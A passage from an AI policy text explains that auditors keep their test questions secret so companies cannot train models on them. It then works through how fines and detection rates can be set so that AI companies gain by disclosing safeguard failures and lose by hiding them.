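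Auditors also need to keep their questions secret, because a company that learns them can train its model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to do this.

Heavy penalties may discourage candour, as Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old commitment to pause had done. As with incident reports, a company compares the penalty for admitting a problem with the expected penalty for hiding it. Suppose a safeguard fails more often than the company's framework allows. If the fine for hiding this is $1 million and the state catches 20% of such cases, the penalty for admitting it has to stay below $200,000. Doubling both penalties would not help, but catching more cases would. If random checks of content raised the detection rate to 90%, the state could charge almost $900,000 for the failure itself and the company would still do better by admitting it. Checking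 documents well therefore lets the state punish bad conduct without giving companies a reason to conceal it. However, this works only if the company has to report the failure rate. If it may describe the safeguard as "appropriate" and leave out the figure, it avoids both penalties.
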